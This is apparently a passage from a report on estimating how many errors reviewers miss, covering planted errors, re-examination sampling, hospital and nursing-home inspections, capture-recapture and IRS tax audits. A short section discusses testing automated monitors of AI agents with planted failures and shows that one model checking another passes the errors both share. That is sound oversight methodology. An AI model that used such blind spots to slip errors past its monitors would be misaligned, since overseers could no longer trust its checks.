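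Even the early gain is hard to interpret. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the training-day group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. All three papers were bad, so reviewers had no sound ones to reject by mistake, and we can't tell whether training made them better at distinguishing good work from bad or just harsher.

When a case contains several errors, counting the ones reviewers find can understate how well they judge it. The untrained reviewers found less than a quarter of the major errors in the second paper, yet 76% reached the right verdict. Reviewers who have already found fatal flaws have little reason to look for more. A reviewer in another *BMJ* test, which used eight planted errors, explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. An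 error count would have scored him as missing at least five. Planting one error per case avoids this problem when reviewers only have to approve or reject.

Other features of the trial may have made reviewers look better than usual. They knew the papers were part of a study. Some found the published originals, realised that someone had corrupted the text and looked harder. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued. But some reviewers may have made less effort because the exercise was artificial and unpaid.

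### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports continually test their baggage screeners with planted threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real belongings, then records whether the screener flags it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate have to retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

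Screeners caught 88% of these false threats at the airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The researchers asked 51 screeners there to rate the realism of 600 images containing such threats. About 34% looked unrealistic, after correcting for the extra missed images in the sample. Some threats lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object, and others were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Threats looked unrealistic in 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those showing bags.

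Unrealistic threats should generally be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real ones screeners would catch. In the most extreme case, screeners would have caught every unrealistic image, and all 12 misses in every 100 images would fall among the 66 realistic ones. The detection rate for realistic images would then be 54 out of 66, or 82%, so the unrealistic images raised the overall rate by at most six percentage points. This calculation doesn't account for an attacker who hides a bomb better than the software does, or for flaws in the images that screeners did not consciously notice.

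The false threats are more dependable for comparing screeners, since screeners who catch more of them also do better on a certification test of threat detection.

### Planted errors in AI advice and medical reports

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult versions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

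Physicians given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered set, which included three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, physicians got about 62% of the cases with planted errors right, or 54% by the trial's adjusted estimate. They probably recognised a smaller share of the errors, because consulting the AI was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Some of the others may have reached the right diagnosis without seeing the bad advice.

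In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 Chinese radiologists check 100 reports written by other doctors. Half of the reports were sound, and the other half contained a total of 64 planted errors. Trainees caught just over half of the errors, while more experienced radiologists caught between 69% and 94%. Trainees caught between a quarter and a half of the critical omissions. Litvak's AI reviewers also did badly on omissions, so a test that plants only wrong words and numbers may overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

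Shen and colleagues deliberately gave the test a high error rate, 64 per 100 reports, to make comparisons easier. When they ran an AI checker on 800 real reports, senior radiologists confirmed 117 of the errors it flagged, or about 15 per 100 reports. The real rate may be higher, since the AI will have missed some errors, but these radiologists almost certainly encountered errors more often in the test than at work.

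### Matching planted errors to real ones

A test with enough cases can still misestimate the detection rate if its mix of error types differs from the mix in real work. Suppose 25 of Nevada's 50 altered drafts cite the wrong law and 25 neglect a document. Referees catch 13 of the first kind (52%) and 2 of the second (8%), or 15 of 50 overall (30%). The detection rate at work would be about 43% if wrong laws made up 80% of the tool's real errors, and about 17% if neglected documents did. That range is about as wide as the statistical interval, and planting more errors in the same proportions would not narrow it.

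The remedy is to weight each type's detection rate by its share of real errors, which the agency can estimate by rechecking a random sample of real cases. Litvak suggests another way to estimate the shares. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the planted errors of one type, there are probably ten times as many real errors of that type as they have found. He admits that this fails for any type that reviewers never catch.

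Some faults are also hard to plant. Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that finding inserted errors has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences, and cares more about whether a reviewer engages with the core scientific issues. Similarly, a referee may catch every wrong statute and still approve a ruling that weighs the testimony badly. Experts could write such rulings for a test, but they might disagree about which ones were wrong. A planted-error score therefore applies only to the kinds of error in the test.

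### How testing changes the reviewers

Reviewers who see many planted errors may learn to recognise them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch over time, but that share could rise for this reason or because reviewers are paying more attention. To find out which, the organisation can have someone new write a fresh set of errors. If the share drops back, reviewers had probably learned the style of the old ones. The organisation can also mix planted errors with real ones from past cases and ask experienced reviewers to tell them apart, which they should do little better than if they were guessing.

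Airports could make false threats more convincing by placing more of them in bags, although Riz à Porta and colleagues would still put some in trays so that screeners keep looking there. Staff could also check complete images in advance, but these show a different bag from the one on the belt, so they work only where the screener can't see the real bag. Text is easier to check, and the organisation can discard each altered draft after one use.

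Planting errors also raises the error rate that reviewers see. If 2% of 10,000 drafts are already wrong, altering 50 sound ones raises the share to 2.5%, and altering 1,000 raises it to 12%. People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, so a short, intensive test will overstate how many they catch in an ordinary week. To avoid this, an organisation can plant a small number of errors over a long period or keep planting them permanently, as airports do. With permanent planting, reviewers get used to the higher error rate, which may also help them catch real errors. If the planting stops, the measured catch rate no longer applies.

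None of these studies measured how much the deception damages trust. A referee who expects punishment for a missed test might reject anything doubtful, which would show up as false flags on the sound drafts. The organisation can reduce this risk by announcing the programme in advance, telling reviewers the result of each test soon afterwards, and not disciplining anyone over a few misses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* expects such tests to help reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. That seems more likely if reviewers think the tests are fair. Similarly, Riz à Porta and colleagues expect more realistic images to make screeners take their scores more seriously.

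### The people behind AI monitors

At the leading AI companies, software now does most of the checking of AI agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. Apollo Research has planted failures of varying severity in records of real agent activity to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. No one has published a comparable test of the people who review the cases these monitors flag.

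*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the whole chain, including activity that the monitors don't cover. A company could plant failures in agent activity and follow each one to see whether the monitor passes it on and whether a person then flags it. If the monitor passed on 40 of 50 planted failures and people flagged 24 of those, the monitor's detection rate would be 80% and the reviewers' 60%, but the company would have caught only 48% of the planted failures.

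## Re-examining a random sample of what was passed

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To learn about real mistakes, an organisation has to go back to the cases its reviewers approved. Checking all of them again would usually cost too much, but the organisation can estimate how many contain errors by drawing a random sample and having someone examine each case more thoroughly than the first reviewer did.

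### From a sample to a detection rate

The calculation takes two lines:

estimated misses = passed cases × escape rate in the sample

estimated detection rate = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + estimated misses)

In the running example, the reviewer caught 60 errors and passed 9,880 cases. Suppose a second checker re-examines 400 of the passed cases, drawn at random, and finds 6 wrong. The escape rate in the sample is 1.5%, which implies about 148 misses among all 9,880. The estimated detection rate is 60 out of 208, or 29%.

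The organisation would be lucky to get an estimate this close to the true detection rate of 30%, because another sample of 400 cases could easily have contained three errors, or ten. The 95% interval for the escape rate runs from about 0.55% to 3.2%, which gives an interval of about 16% to 52% for the detection rate, so the organisation can't tell whether the reviewer catches a sixth of the errors or half of them. These figures use the exact binomial interval, which is more cautious than the Wilson formula when a sample contains only a few errors.

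The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains, and errors are rare. Re-examining 1,600 cases and finding 24 errors would narrow the interval for the detection rate to between 21% and 39%. But if each check takes an hour, even 400 checks take one person ten weeks. Finding no errors in 400 cases would show only that the detection rate is probably above 45%, because by the rule of thumb for runs without a miss, the escape rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 74 misses.

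Two precautions reduce bias in the estimate. Someone other than the reviewer should draw the sample, after the reviewer has decided, so that the reviewer can't take special care over the cases that will be checked. The second checker should not know what the first reviewer decided. A checker who sees only approved cases will soon guess, so it helps to mix in some rejected ones. Rechecking those also shows whether the 60 catches really were errors.

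What the result means depends on the evidence the second checker has. Suppose that 4 of the 6 errors were visible in the file the reviewer had, and the second checker found the other 2 only by listening to a recording of the hearing. Of the errors visible in the file, the reviewer caught 60 and missed about 99, so recognition was about 38%, while detection was still 29%. A second checker who saw only the original file would have found just the 4 visible errors and estimated detection at about 38%.

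### Sampling risky cases more heavily

An organisation can get more from the same 400 checks if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose it can pick out 1,000 of the 9,880 approvals as risky, perhaps because the AI reported low confidence or a second AI system disagreed with it. It re-examines 150 of these and finds 18 errors (12%). It also re-examines 250 of the other 8,880 and finds 1 error (0.4%). It then scales up each group separately:

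| Group | Passed cases | Re-examined | Errors found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 150 | 18 | 120 |
| Other | 8,880 | 250 | 1 | 36 |
| Total | 9,880 | 400 | 19 | 156 |

The estimated detection rate is 60 out of 216, or 28%, with a rough 95% interval of 15% to 38%. The interval is 23 points wide, compared with 36 for the simple sample, and nearly all of the improvement is at the upper end. The sample now has enough errors to rule out a detection rate of 50%, but not a very low one, because a single error among the 250 ordinary cases could represent anywhere from 1 to nearly 200 misses.

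This is why the organisation cannot re-examine only the risky group. If it had, it would have estimated 120 misses and reported a detection rate of 33%, with no way of knowing about errors elsewhere. It also has to scale up each group's errors to the group's full size before adding them together. Dividing 19 errors by 400 checks would give an escape rate of almost 5%, three times too high.

### The elusion test

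Lawyers use the same method when they search for evidence. Each side in an American lawsuit may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of a million or more, which software or junior lawyers sort. To check the sorting, a lawyer draws a random sample from the documents marked irrelevant and counts the relevant ones. This is called an elusion test because it measures how many relevant documents eluded the search. The elusion rate corresponds to the escape rate, and what lawyers call recall corresponds to the detection rate.

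A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of a million are relevant, and a search finds 5,000 of them. The discarded pile then holds about 995,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant, so the elusion rate is 0.5% even though the search missed half the relevant documents. A team that discarded the entire collection unread would have an elusion rate of only 1%. The test is informative only when reviewers convert the elusion rate into a number of missed documents and compare it with the number found. For years, the American government published a figure with a similar weakness about its hospital inspectors.

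### Second inspections of hospitals

Hospitals in the United States must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, will pay them. A hospital can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor to do so. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, accepts an approved accreditor's verdict as proof that the hospital meets the conditions. The Joint Commission accredits more than 80% of the hospitals that choose private accreditation.

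Congress has required checks on the Joint Commission's hospital inspections since 1972. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes how they worked. State inspectors did their own full inspection within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two for serious deficiencies, meaning those that substantially limit a hospital's capacity to give adequate care or that harm patients' health and safety. If the state inspectors reported even one serious deficiency with no comparable finding in the accreditor's report, CMS counted the accreditor's whole inspection as a failure. The "disparity rate" was the share of the compared inspections that failed.

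In fiscal 2019, the last full year of these checks, state inspectors revisited 99 hospitals, about 3% of those accredited. They found serious deficiencies at 48, and the accreditors had missed at least one at 42 of these. The disparity rate was therefore 42 out of 99, or 42%.

The accreditors' record was worse than this rate suggests, because its denominator includes hospitals with no serious deficiencies. The federal regulation that defined the rate, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 488.1*, gives a worked example. State inspectors visit 200 facilities and find 60 seriously deficient. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies at 22 of the 60, so it missed 38. The official rate divides those 38 by all 200 facilities, which gives 19%. But the accreditor missed 63% of the 60 deficient facilities, so its detection rate was 37%.

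The same recalculation changes how the different kinds of facility compare. The first four columns below come from the CMS report, and the last divides the misses by the number of deficient facilities:

| Facilities, fiscal 2019 | Re-inspected | Seriously deficient | At least one deficiency missed | Disparity rate | Misses as share of deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
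| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Small rural hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors of home health agencies did five times better than accreditors of hospitals by the official rate, but no better by the last column. Their official rate was better because home health agencies had fewer serious deficiencies to miss. CMS explains that this is mainly because these agencies treat patients at home and have no buildings for inspectors to fault.

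The last column is also limited because one missed deficiency was enough to fail an inspection. An accreditor that reported three serious deficiencies out of four counted the same as one that reported none. The 88% is therefore the share of deficient hospitals where the accreditor missed at least one serious deficiency, and the share of individual deficiencies missed must have been lower, perhaps much lower. For example, the Joint Commission failed on all five psychiatric hospitals re-inspected in early fiscal 2020, although it had made some findings comparable to the state's at every one.

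Some of the misses concerned buildings and fire safety rather than care, but these don't account for the whole result. At the 88 Joint Commission hospitals re-inspected in fiscal 2019, the disparity rate was 31% for health and safety and 23% for the physical environment.

CMS also cautions that small samples may push the rate up, comparing 12 failures in 77 re-inspections (16%) with 12 in 38 (32%). But a smaller sample makes the rate less certain, not higher on average, because an agency that re-inspects half as many hospitals should expect to find about half as many failures.

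### Watching the inspectors instead

CMS stopped the second inspections on 4 March 2020, when it suspended all non-emergency inspections because of COVID-19. It never resumed the second inspections for accredited hospitals. Before the suspension, it had tried another method, in which government observers accompany the accreditor's inspectors.

The first trial covered 30 inspections in 17 states between June 2018 and August 2019. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the rule that made the new method permanent, lists what the observers saw. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a finding called for more investigation. Some used yes-or-no checklists, with which inspectors could overlook subtle problems running through a whole hospital. Inspectors sometimes accepted a hospital's word that it complied, without looking at documents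 or observing the work. A disparity rate would not have shown these practices, which help explain why accreditors missed so much.

In February 2024 CMS proposed to use both methods. It would have kept the second inspections, renaming their result the "outcome disparity rate", and added a "process disparity rate" from the watched ones. The final rule, published on 16 June 2026, dropped the second inspections and the outcome rate and adopted only the process rate. It takes effect on 16 June 2027. The new rate works like this:

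process disparity rate = (conditions the inspector should examine − conditions the observer sees examined) ÷ conditions the inspector should examine

If an inspector should examine 100 conditions and examines only 75, the new rate is 25%. An inspector who examined all 100 but missed every deficiency would score a perfect 0%. The new rate measures whether inspectors look, and no longer measures, even crudely, whether they find the deficiencies that are there. Observers can still report deficiencies that inspectors overlook, and CMS can act on them, but they don't count toward the rate.

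Most commenters on the second inspections wanted CMS to phase them out or abandon them. They objected that hospitals had to undergo two full inspections within 60 days, that there were too few government inspectors, and that a hospital may change between visits. CMS concluded that watching accreditors work is less of a burden and gives a more accurate picture of how they do it. The claim about burden is convincing. Watching does show an inspector's method more accurately, but CMS offered no evidence that accreditors who score well on method miss fewer deficiencies. The accreditors and hospitals that welcomed the change also had an interest in it, since the old method had produced embarrassing figures.

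Inspectors may also work more carefully with an observer beside them. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to watched inspections, and was reassured when the same people seldom turned up twice. That doesn't show whether an ordinary team works as usual when each member has a government observer. In the trials, the accreditors knew in advance which inspections CMS would watch. Under the rule, they must not know in future, but CMS expects trouble arranging this and may not always enforce it. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements took place after the auditors had left, so the checking could not change how they took a particular reading.

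The rule does put some pressure on accreditors. One that falls below a CMS standard must produce a correction plan within 10 business days, which CMS can publish. Hospital inspections must also be unannounced. According to a CMS (2026) memo to state agencies, some accreditors had given facilities advance notice or let them choose periods when they would not be inspected.

The rule also limits the consulting that accreditors sell to the facilities they inspect, which can include mock inspections. A CMS (2026) fact sheet notes that accreditors often provided these services just before the real inspection. Under the rule, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility:

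- before its first accreditation inspection;
- in the 12 months before its next scheduled one;
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor has received about it.

Accreditors can still legally sell advice to a hospital for 24 months after inspecting it, or about two years out of three, since they must inspect at least every three years. They must use separate staff for consulting, and their inspectors may not market it. The hospital also still chooses the accreditor and pays the fee. The rule therefore removes the most obvious conflict, in which a company prepares a hospital for the company's own inspection, but leaves the commercial relationship in place.

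### Re-inspected nursing homes

The two methods can be compared in nursing homes, where CMS has used both. State agencies inspect the homes under contract with CMS. Federal inspectors either accompany the state team or inspect some of the same homes again afterward.

*Nursing Homes* (2008), a report by the federal audit office GAO, analysed 976 second inspections from fiscal 2002 to 2007. In about 15% of them, the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them at risk of death or serious injury. In about 70%, the state team had missed a lesser deficiency that could cause more than minimal harm. The most common misses concerned the quality of care, such as preventing pressure sores and making sure that residents ate and drank enough.

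GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) added another year of data. In total, 161 of 1,139 second inspections (14%) found a serious deficiency that state inspectors had missed. Including deficiencies that state inspectors had noticed but rated too mildly raised the share to 15.5%.

Like the disparity rate, the 15% is a share of all re-inspected homes, including those where nothing serious was wrong. State inspectors cited about one home in five for a serious deficiency in fiscal 2007, so serious misses were nearly as common among re-inspected homes as serious citations were nationally. The comparison is rough, because a home can be in both groups and because CMS did not choose the re-inspected homes at random. GAO warns that the results therefore cannot be projected to all state inspections. A random sample of the same size would have allowed that projection.

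Federal inspectors also watched 4,023 state inspections over the first six years and saw weaknesses in how state teams investigated and how they combined evidence to reach a decision. In nine states, at least a quarter of second inspections found serious deficiencies that state inspectors had missed. Six of those states also scored below the national average on both skills, which suggests that watching inspectors reveals something relevant to misses. But the other three did not score below average on both, so an agency that relied on watching alone might have thought their inspectors were adequate. GAO recommended that CMS regularly compare the results of watching with those of second inspections. CMS later did so, but for hospitals it will soon have only one of the two.

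Second inspections of nursing homes continue, though KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* reports that CMS planned fewer federal checks for fiscal 2026 because of the 2025 government shutdown. Many states now hire contractors to inspect homes, and CMS hires some of the same contractors for the second inspections, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the health department's internal watchdog. These contractors have a reason to find few missed deficiencies when they check their own work or a client's.

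### New York's hiring law

Re-examination takes less work when the first reviewer worked from documents. The New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems that the city had missed when it enforced Local Law 144. They found these without visiting anyone, by reopening the bias audits that the city had already reviewed.

The city's review would look good only if the Comptroller's staff were wrong about nearly all of the 17 problems they reported. Even if 12 were mistaken, the city would still have caught only 1 problem in 6. However, the comparison can't show how well employers across the city comply unless the 32 companies in it were typical.

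Most AI decisions are more like this case than a hospital case, because they leave a file that someone can reopen. The organisation has to keep that file as the reviewer saw it, including the AI's output. Otherwise a later update to the system or the record may introduce an error that wasn't there during the review, or remove one that the reviewer missed.

### When conditions change between checks

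A second inspection of a hospital can't reopen a file in this way, so some of the deficiencies it finds may be new. CMS assumed that a serious deficiency found by the state had also been there up to 60 days earlier. For the share of deficient hospitals with a miss to fall from 88% to 50%, 36 of the 42 hospitals with a miss would have to have developed the problem after the accreditor left and had no other serious deficiency. That is hard to believe, especially of faults in buildings. The comparison can also undercount misses, because the accreditor may miss a fault that the hospital then repairs before the state inspectors arrive.

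The nursing-home programme handles the problem better. For each new deficiency, federal inspectors must decide whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence available at the time. A deficiency that affects only a resident who moved in after the state inspection does not count. CMS also shortened the gap between the two visits to 10–30 working days. The federal sample must include at least half of the residents whose care the state team examined, and the federal team is expected to match the state team's size. These steps make it more likely that differences between the two reports are due to the inspectors.

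### When the second checker is wrong

Second checkers miss errors too. The state agencies whose judgements were the standard for assessing hospital accreditors also missed serious deficiencies in nursing homes. If they missed some in hospitals as well, the accreditors' true record was probably worse than the published one.

A second checker can also see errors that are not there, and when real errors are rare, even a few false alarms do great damage. In the running example, 6 of the 400 re-examined cases looked wrong. Suppose the second checker mistakenly condemns 1% of sound decisions. That alone would produce about 4 of the 6. If someone has measured how often the second checker is wrong, a standard formula corrects for it:

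true escape rate = (observed escape rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

Here h is the share of real errors that the second checker flags, and f is the share of sound decisions that the second checker wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to the same sample:

| Second checker | True escape rate | Estimated misses | First reviewer's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.5% | 148 | 29% |
| Flags 75% of errors, no false alarms | 2.0% | 198 | 23% |
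| Flags all errors, 1% false alarms | 0.5% | 50 | 55% |

Correcting for a 1% false-alarm rate in the second check nearly doubles the first reviewer's apparent skill, while correcting for a quarter of the errors being overlooked has a modest effect. False alarms also take less work to resolve, because a panel of experts can re-examine all 6 suspect cases in a day, whereas finding the errors the second checker overlooked would mean rechecking the other 394. To estimate how many errors the second checker overlooks, the organisation can plant known errors in the sample and count how many the checker finds.

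The panel will sometimes disagree because the case has no clear answer. One accreditor complained to CMS that observers in the trial had marked it down for not using the methods they preferred, when no federal requirement was at stake. CMS agreed that personal preference should not affect a rating and pointed to its procedure for requesting a second look. A similar dispute could arise over an AI-drafted ruling that weighs the testimony differently than another referee would.

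The organisation can handle this by having two experts judge each suspect case separately and sorting the results into clear errors and arguable ones. If only 3 of the 6 are clear, that implies about 74 clear misses. The reviewer's 60 catches need the same sorting, because some of them may be arguable too. If 40 of them are clear errors, the detection rate for clear errors is 40 out of 114, or 35%, whereas counting all 60 would give 45%. The organisation can then report both 29% for all errors and 35% for clear ones, to show readers how much the disputed cases affect the result.

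## Estimating errors that nobody found

Re-examination works only if the second checker is more reliable than the reviewer, and many organisations have no such checker. They may have two ordinary reviewers who both miss errors, a team of inspectors of unknown ability, or a file of complaints. Statisticians and economists have found ways to estimate from these sources how many errors were missed, but each method depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

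### Overlap between two reviewers

Suppose two people separately review the same 10,000 decisions. The first finds 60 errors, the second finds 100, and 30 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer therefore caught half of the first reviewer's 60. If that person catches half of all errors and found 100, there must be about 200:

total errors ≈ found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

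The first reviewer's detection rate is then 60 out of 200, or 30%. Together the two reviewers found 130 different errors, which leaves about 70 that neither found.

Biologists call this method capture–recapture. They use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces the method to an 1896 estimate of the fish entering a Danish fjord and notes that it applies to any search by two or more people. The paper also finds that the usual formulas often give totals that are too small.

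A quicker way to get the same detection rate is to treat the 100 errors that the second reviewer found as if they had been planted. The first reviewer caught 30 of them, or 30%. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 100 runs from 22% to 40%, but it accounts only for chance variation in sampling. It assumes that the 100 errors are a representative sample of all the errors, including those that nobody found.

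Both reviewers have to see all the cases, and neither should know the other's verdicts. If the second reviewer sees only the cases the first one passed, no error can appear on both lists and the formula doesn't work. The organisation also has to record which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for inspectors who report only totals, but these estimates are less precise than ones that use the overlap.

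Mistaken flags also distort the result. If 20 of the second reviewer's 100 flags were mistaken, and the first reviewer made none of the same mistakes, the estimated total would be 60 × 80 ÷ 30 = 160, and the first reviewer's detection rate would be 37.5% instead of 30%. Someone therefore needs to confirm the flags before counting them.

### Shared blind spots

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which is a more serious problem. If the two lists shared 50 errors instead of 30, the estimated total would fall to 120 and the first reviewer would appear to catch 50% of the errors.

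This can happen even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are obvious and 100 are subtle:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| First reviewer finds | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Second reviewer finds | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Both find, on average | 50 | 0.3 | 50 |

The two reviewers have found 110 different errors and missed 90, nearly all of them subtle, but the formula implies that they missed only 10. Applying the formula to each kind of error separately would help in principle, but the reviewers would usually have no subtle errors in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

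When reviewers share blind spots, capture–recapture gives a minimum for the number of errors and a maximum for the detection rate. If reviewers specialise, it can instead overestimate the number of errors and underestimate the detection rate. A lawyer and an accountant who read the same file may find few errors in common because they look for different things.

An organisation can measure the dependence by giving both reviewers the same planted errors. Suppose that, out of 100, one catches 30, the other catches 50, and they have 25 in common. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about 15 in common. The ratio of actual to expected overlap is 25 ÷ 15, or 1.67. Multiplying the mistaken total of 120 by 1.67 corrects it to 200. If the planted errors are all obvious, this correction will not account for the reviewers' shared tendency to miss subtle ones.

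### When the second reviewer is an AI

A second human reviewer is expensive, so organisations increasingly use an AI model instead, often to check the work of another AI. Whether this second review is independent depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies,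 so shared errors may have become a bigger problem as models improved.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though the tests differ, so the rise from 60% is not a trend. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. An organisation that sent every disagreement to a person would have caught almost all of the majority's errors, but it would also have sent many correct answers for review.

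A model's confidence does not reliably indicate whether its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

These figures describe how often models agree when both are wrong, but an organisation using one model to check another needs to know what share of errors the checker would miss. Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, model B also gets 20 wrong, they are both wrong on 12, and on 9 of those they give the same answer. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides instead by all the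 cases where at least one model is wrong, which gives 9 out of 28, or 32%, and so also reflects how often the models fail together. If B checks A's work by comparing it with its own answer, B would pass 9 of A's 20 errors, or 45%, because it makes the same ones.

Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

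A person and an AI may have fewer blind spots in common than two AIs, but there is little evidence for this. In another test by Kim and colleagues, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. Models from different companies departed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that similarity may come from the human ratings, because one eccentric rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. None of these studies had people and AI models search the same files for errors and counted the errors that both missed, which is the number capture–recapture requires.

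### Differences between inspectors

Capture–recapture needs two people to review the same case. Most inspectorates employ many inspectors but send only one to each case. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method for this situation that uses the differences between inspectors.

Suppose three inspectors each review 100 cases, assigned at random. They find errors in 9, 6 and 3 cases. Since their caseloads should be about equally bad, the differences must come mainly from the inspectors. The best inspector is three times as likely to catch an error as the worst. But these numbers alone don't give anyone's detection rate:

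| | If 10% of cases are wrong | If 20% of cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector who found 9 | 90% | 45% |
| Inspector who found 6 | 60% | 30% |
| Inspector who found 3 | 30% | 15% |

Both columns fit the findings perfectly. Feinstein's method, detection-controlled estimation, tries to choose between them by fitting two equations at once. One predicts violations from the features of the case, such as a taxpayer's income. The other predicts detection, mainly from who did the inspection. The probability of a recorded violation is the product of the two:

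P(violation found) = P(violation) × P(found, given a violation)

Comparing inspectors' detection rates requires assuming that the choice of inspector affects whether a violation is detected but not whether it occurs. That is plausible where taxpayers file their returns before anyone assigns an examiner. Estimates of the absolute detection rates depend on much more fragile assumptions about the form of the equations. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, explains that the model in effect picks out a group of "best" examiners, gives them high detection rates, and measures everyone else against them. The best examiners' estimated rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model.

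Feinstein had already applied the approach to nuclear safety in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989). He analysed more than 1,000 government inspections of reactors, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and violations that persisted between visits. He used the model to study how detection varied among inspectors and how undetected violations related to abnormal events at the plants.

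The tax study used unusually thorough audits by the US Internal Revenue Service of 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. Examiners may find only part of the income a taxpayer has hidden, so Feinstein modelled the fraction they detected. For each year, he estimated separate detection rates for the 43 examiners who had handled at least 15 of the returns. On average, examiners detected about half of the evaded income. Estimated total evasion was therefore 1.94 times the detected amount for 1982 and 1.96 times for 1985, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

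These figures have some outside support. In a 1976 study, the IRS had examiners recheck certain returns using information that ordinary examiners lacked, and it derived its own multipliers largely from the results. For 1987, Feinstein's method put total unpaid tax at $83.7 billion and the IRS's put it at $84.9 billion. Both totals include the same $17.9 billion for companies and people who filed no return, which makes the match less impressive, but the estimates for people who did file are also close.

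When Feinstein modelled hidden income and inflated deductions separately, examiners appeared to be slightly worse at detecting the deductions. Deductions leave a paper trail, so they should be easier to catch, and he took the result as a warning against trusting the absolute rates. He also assumed that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. If they sometimes do, the estimate of total evasion would be too high.

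The IRS still uses a version of the method. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that using it raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting in 2014–2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, so nearly half of the total is money that no examiner found. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing why examiners miss so much. In July 2025 the IRS said it was working with an outside group on a new method.

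The IRS also acknowledges that even its top examiners may not consistently detect sophisticated evasion, such as income that passes through partnerships or sits in offshore accounts. The model uses the best examiners as the benchmark for the others, so the estimate leaves out any income they all miss. This shared blind spot probably makes rich taxpayers look more honest than they are.

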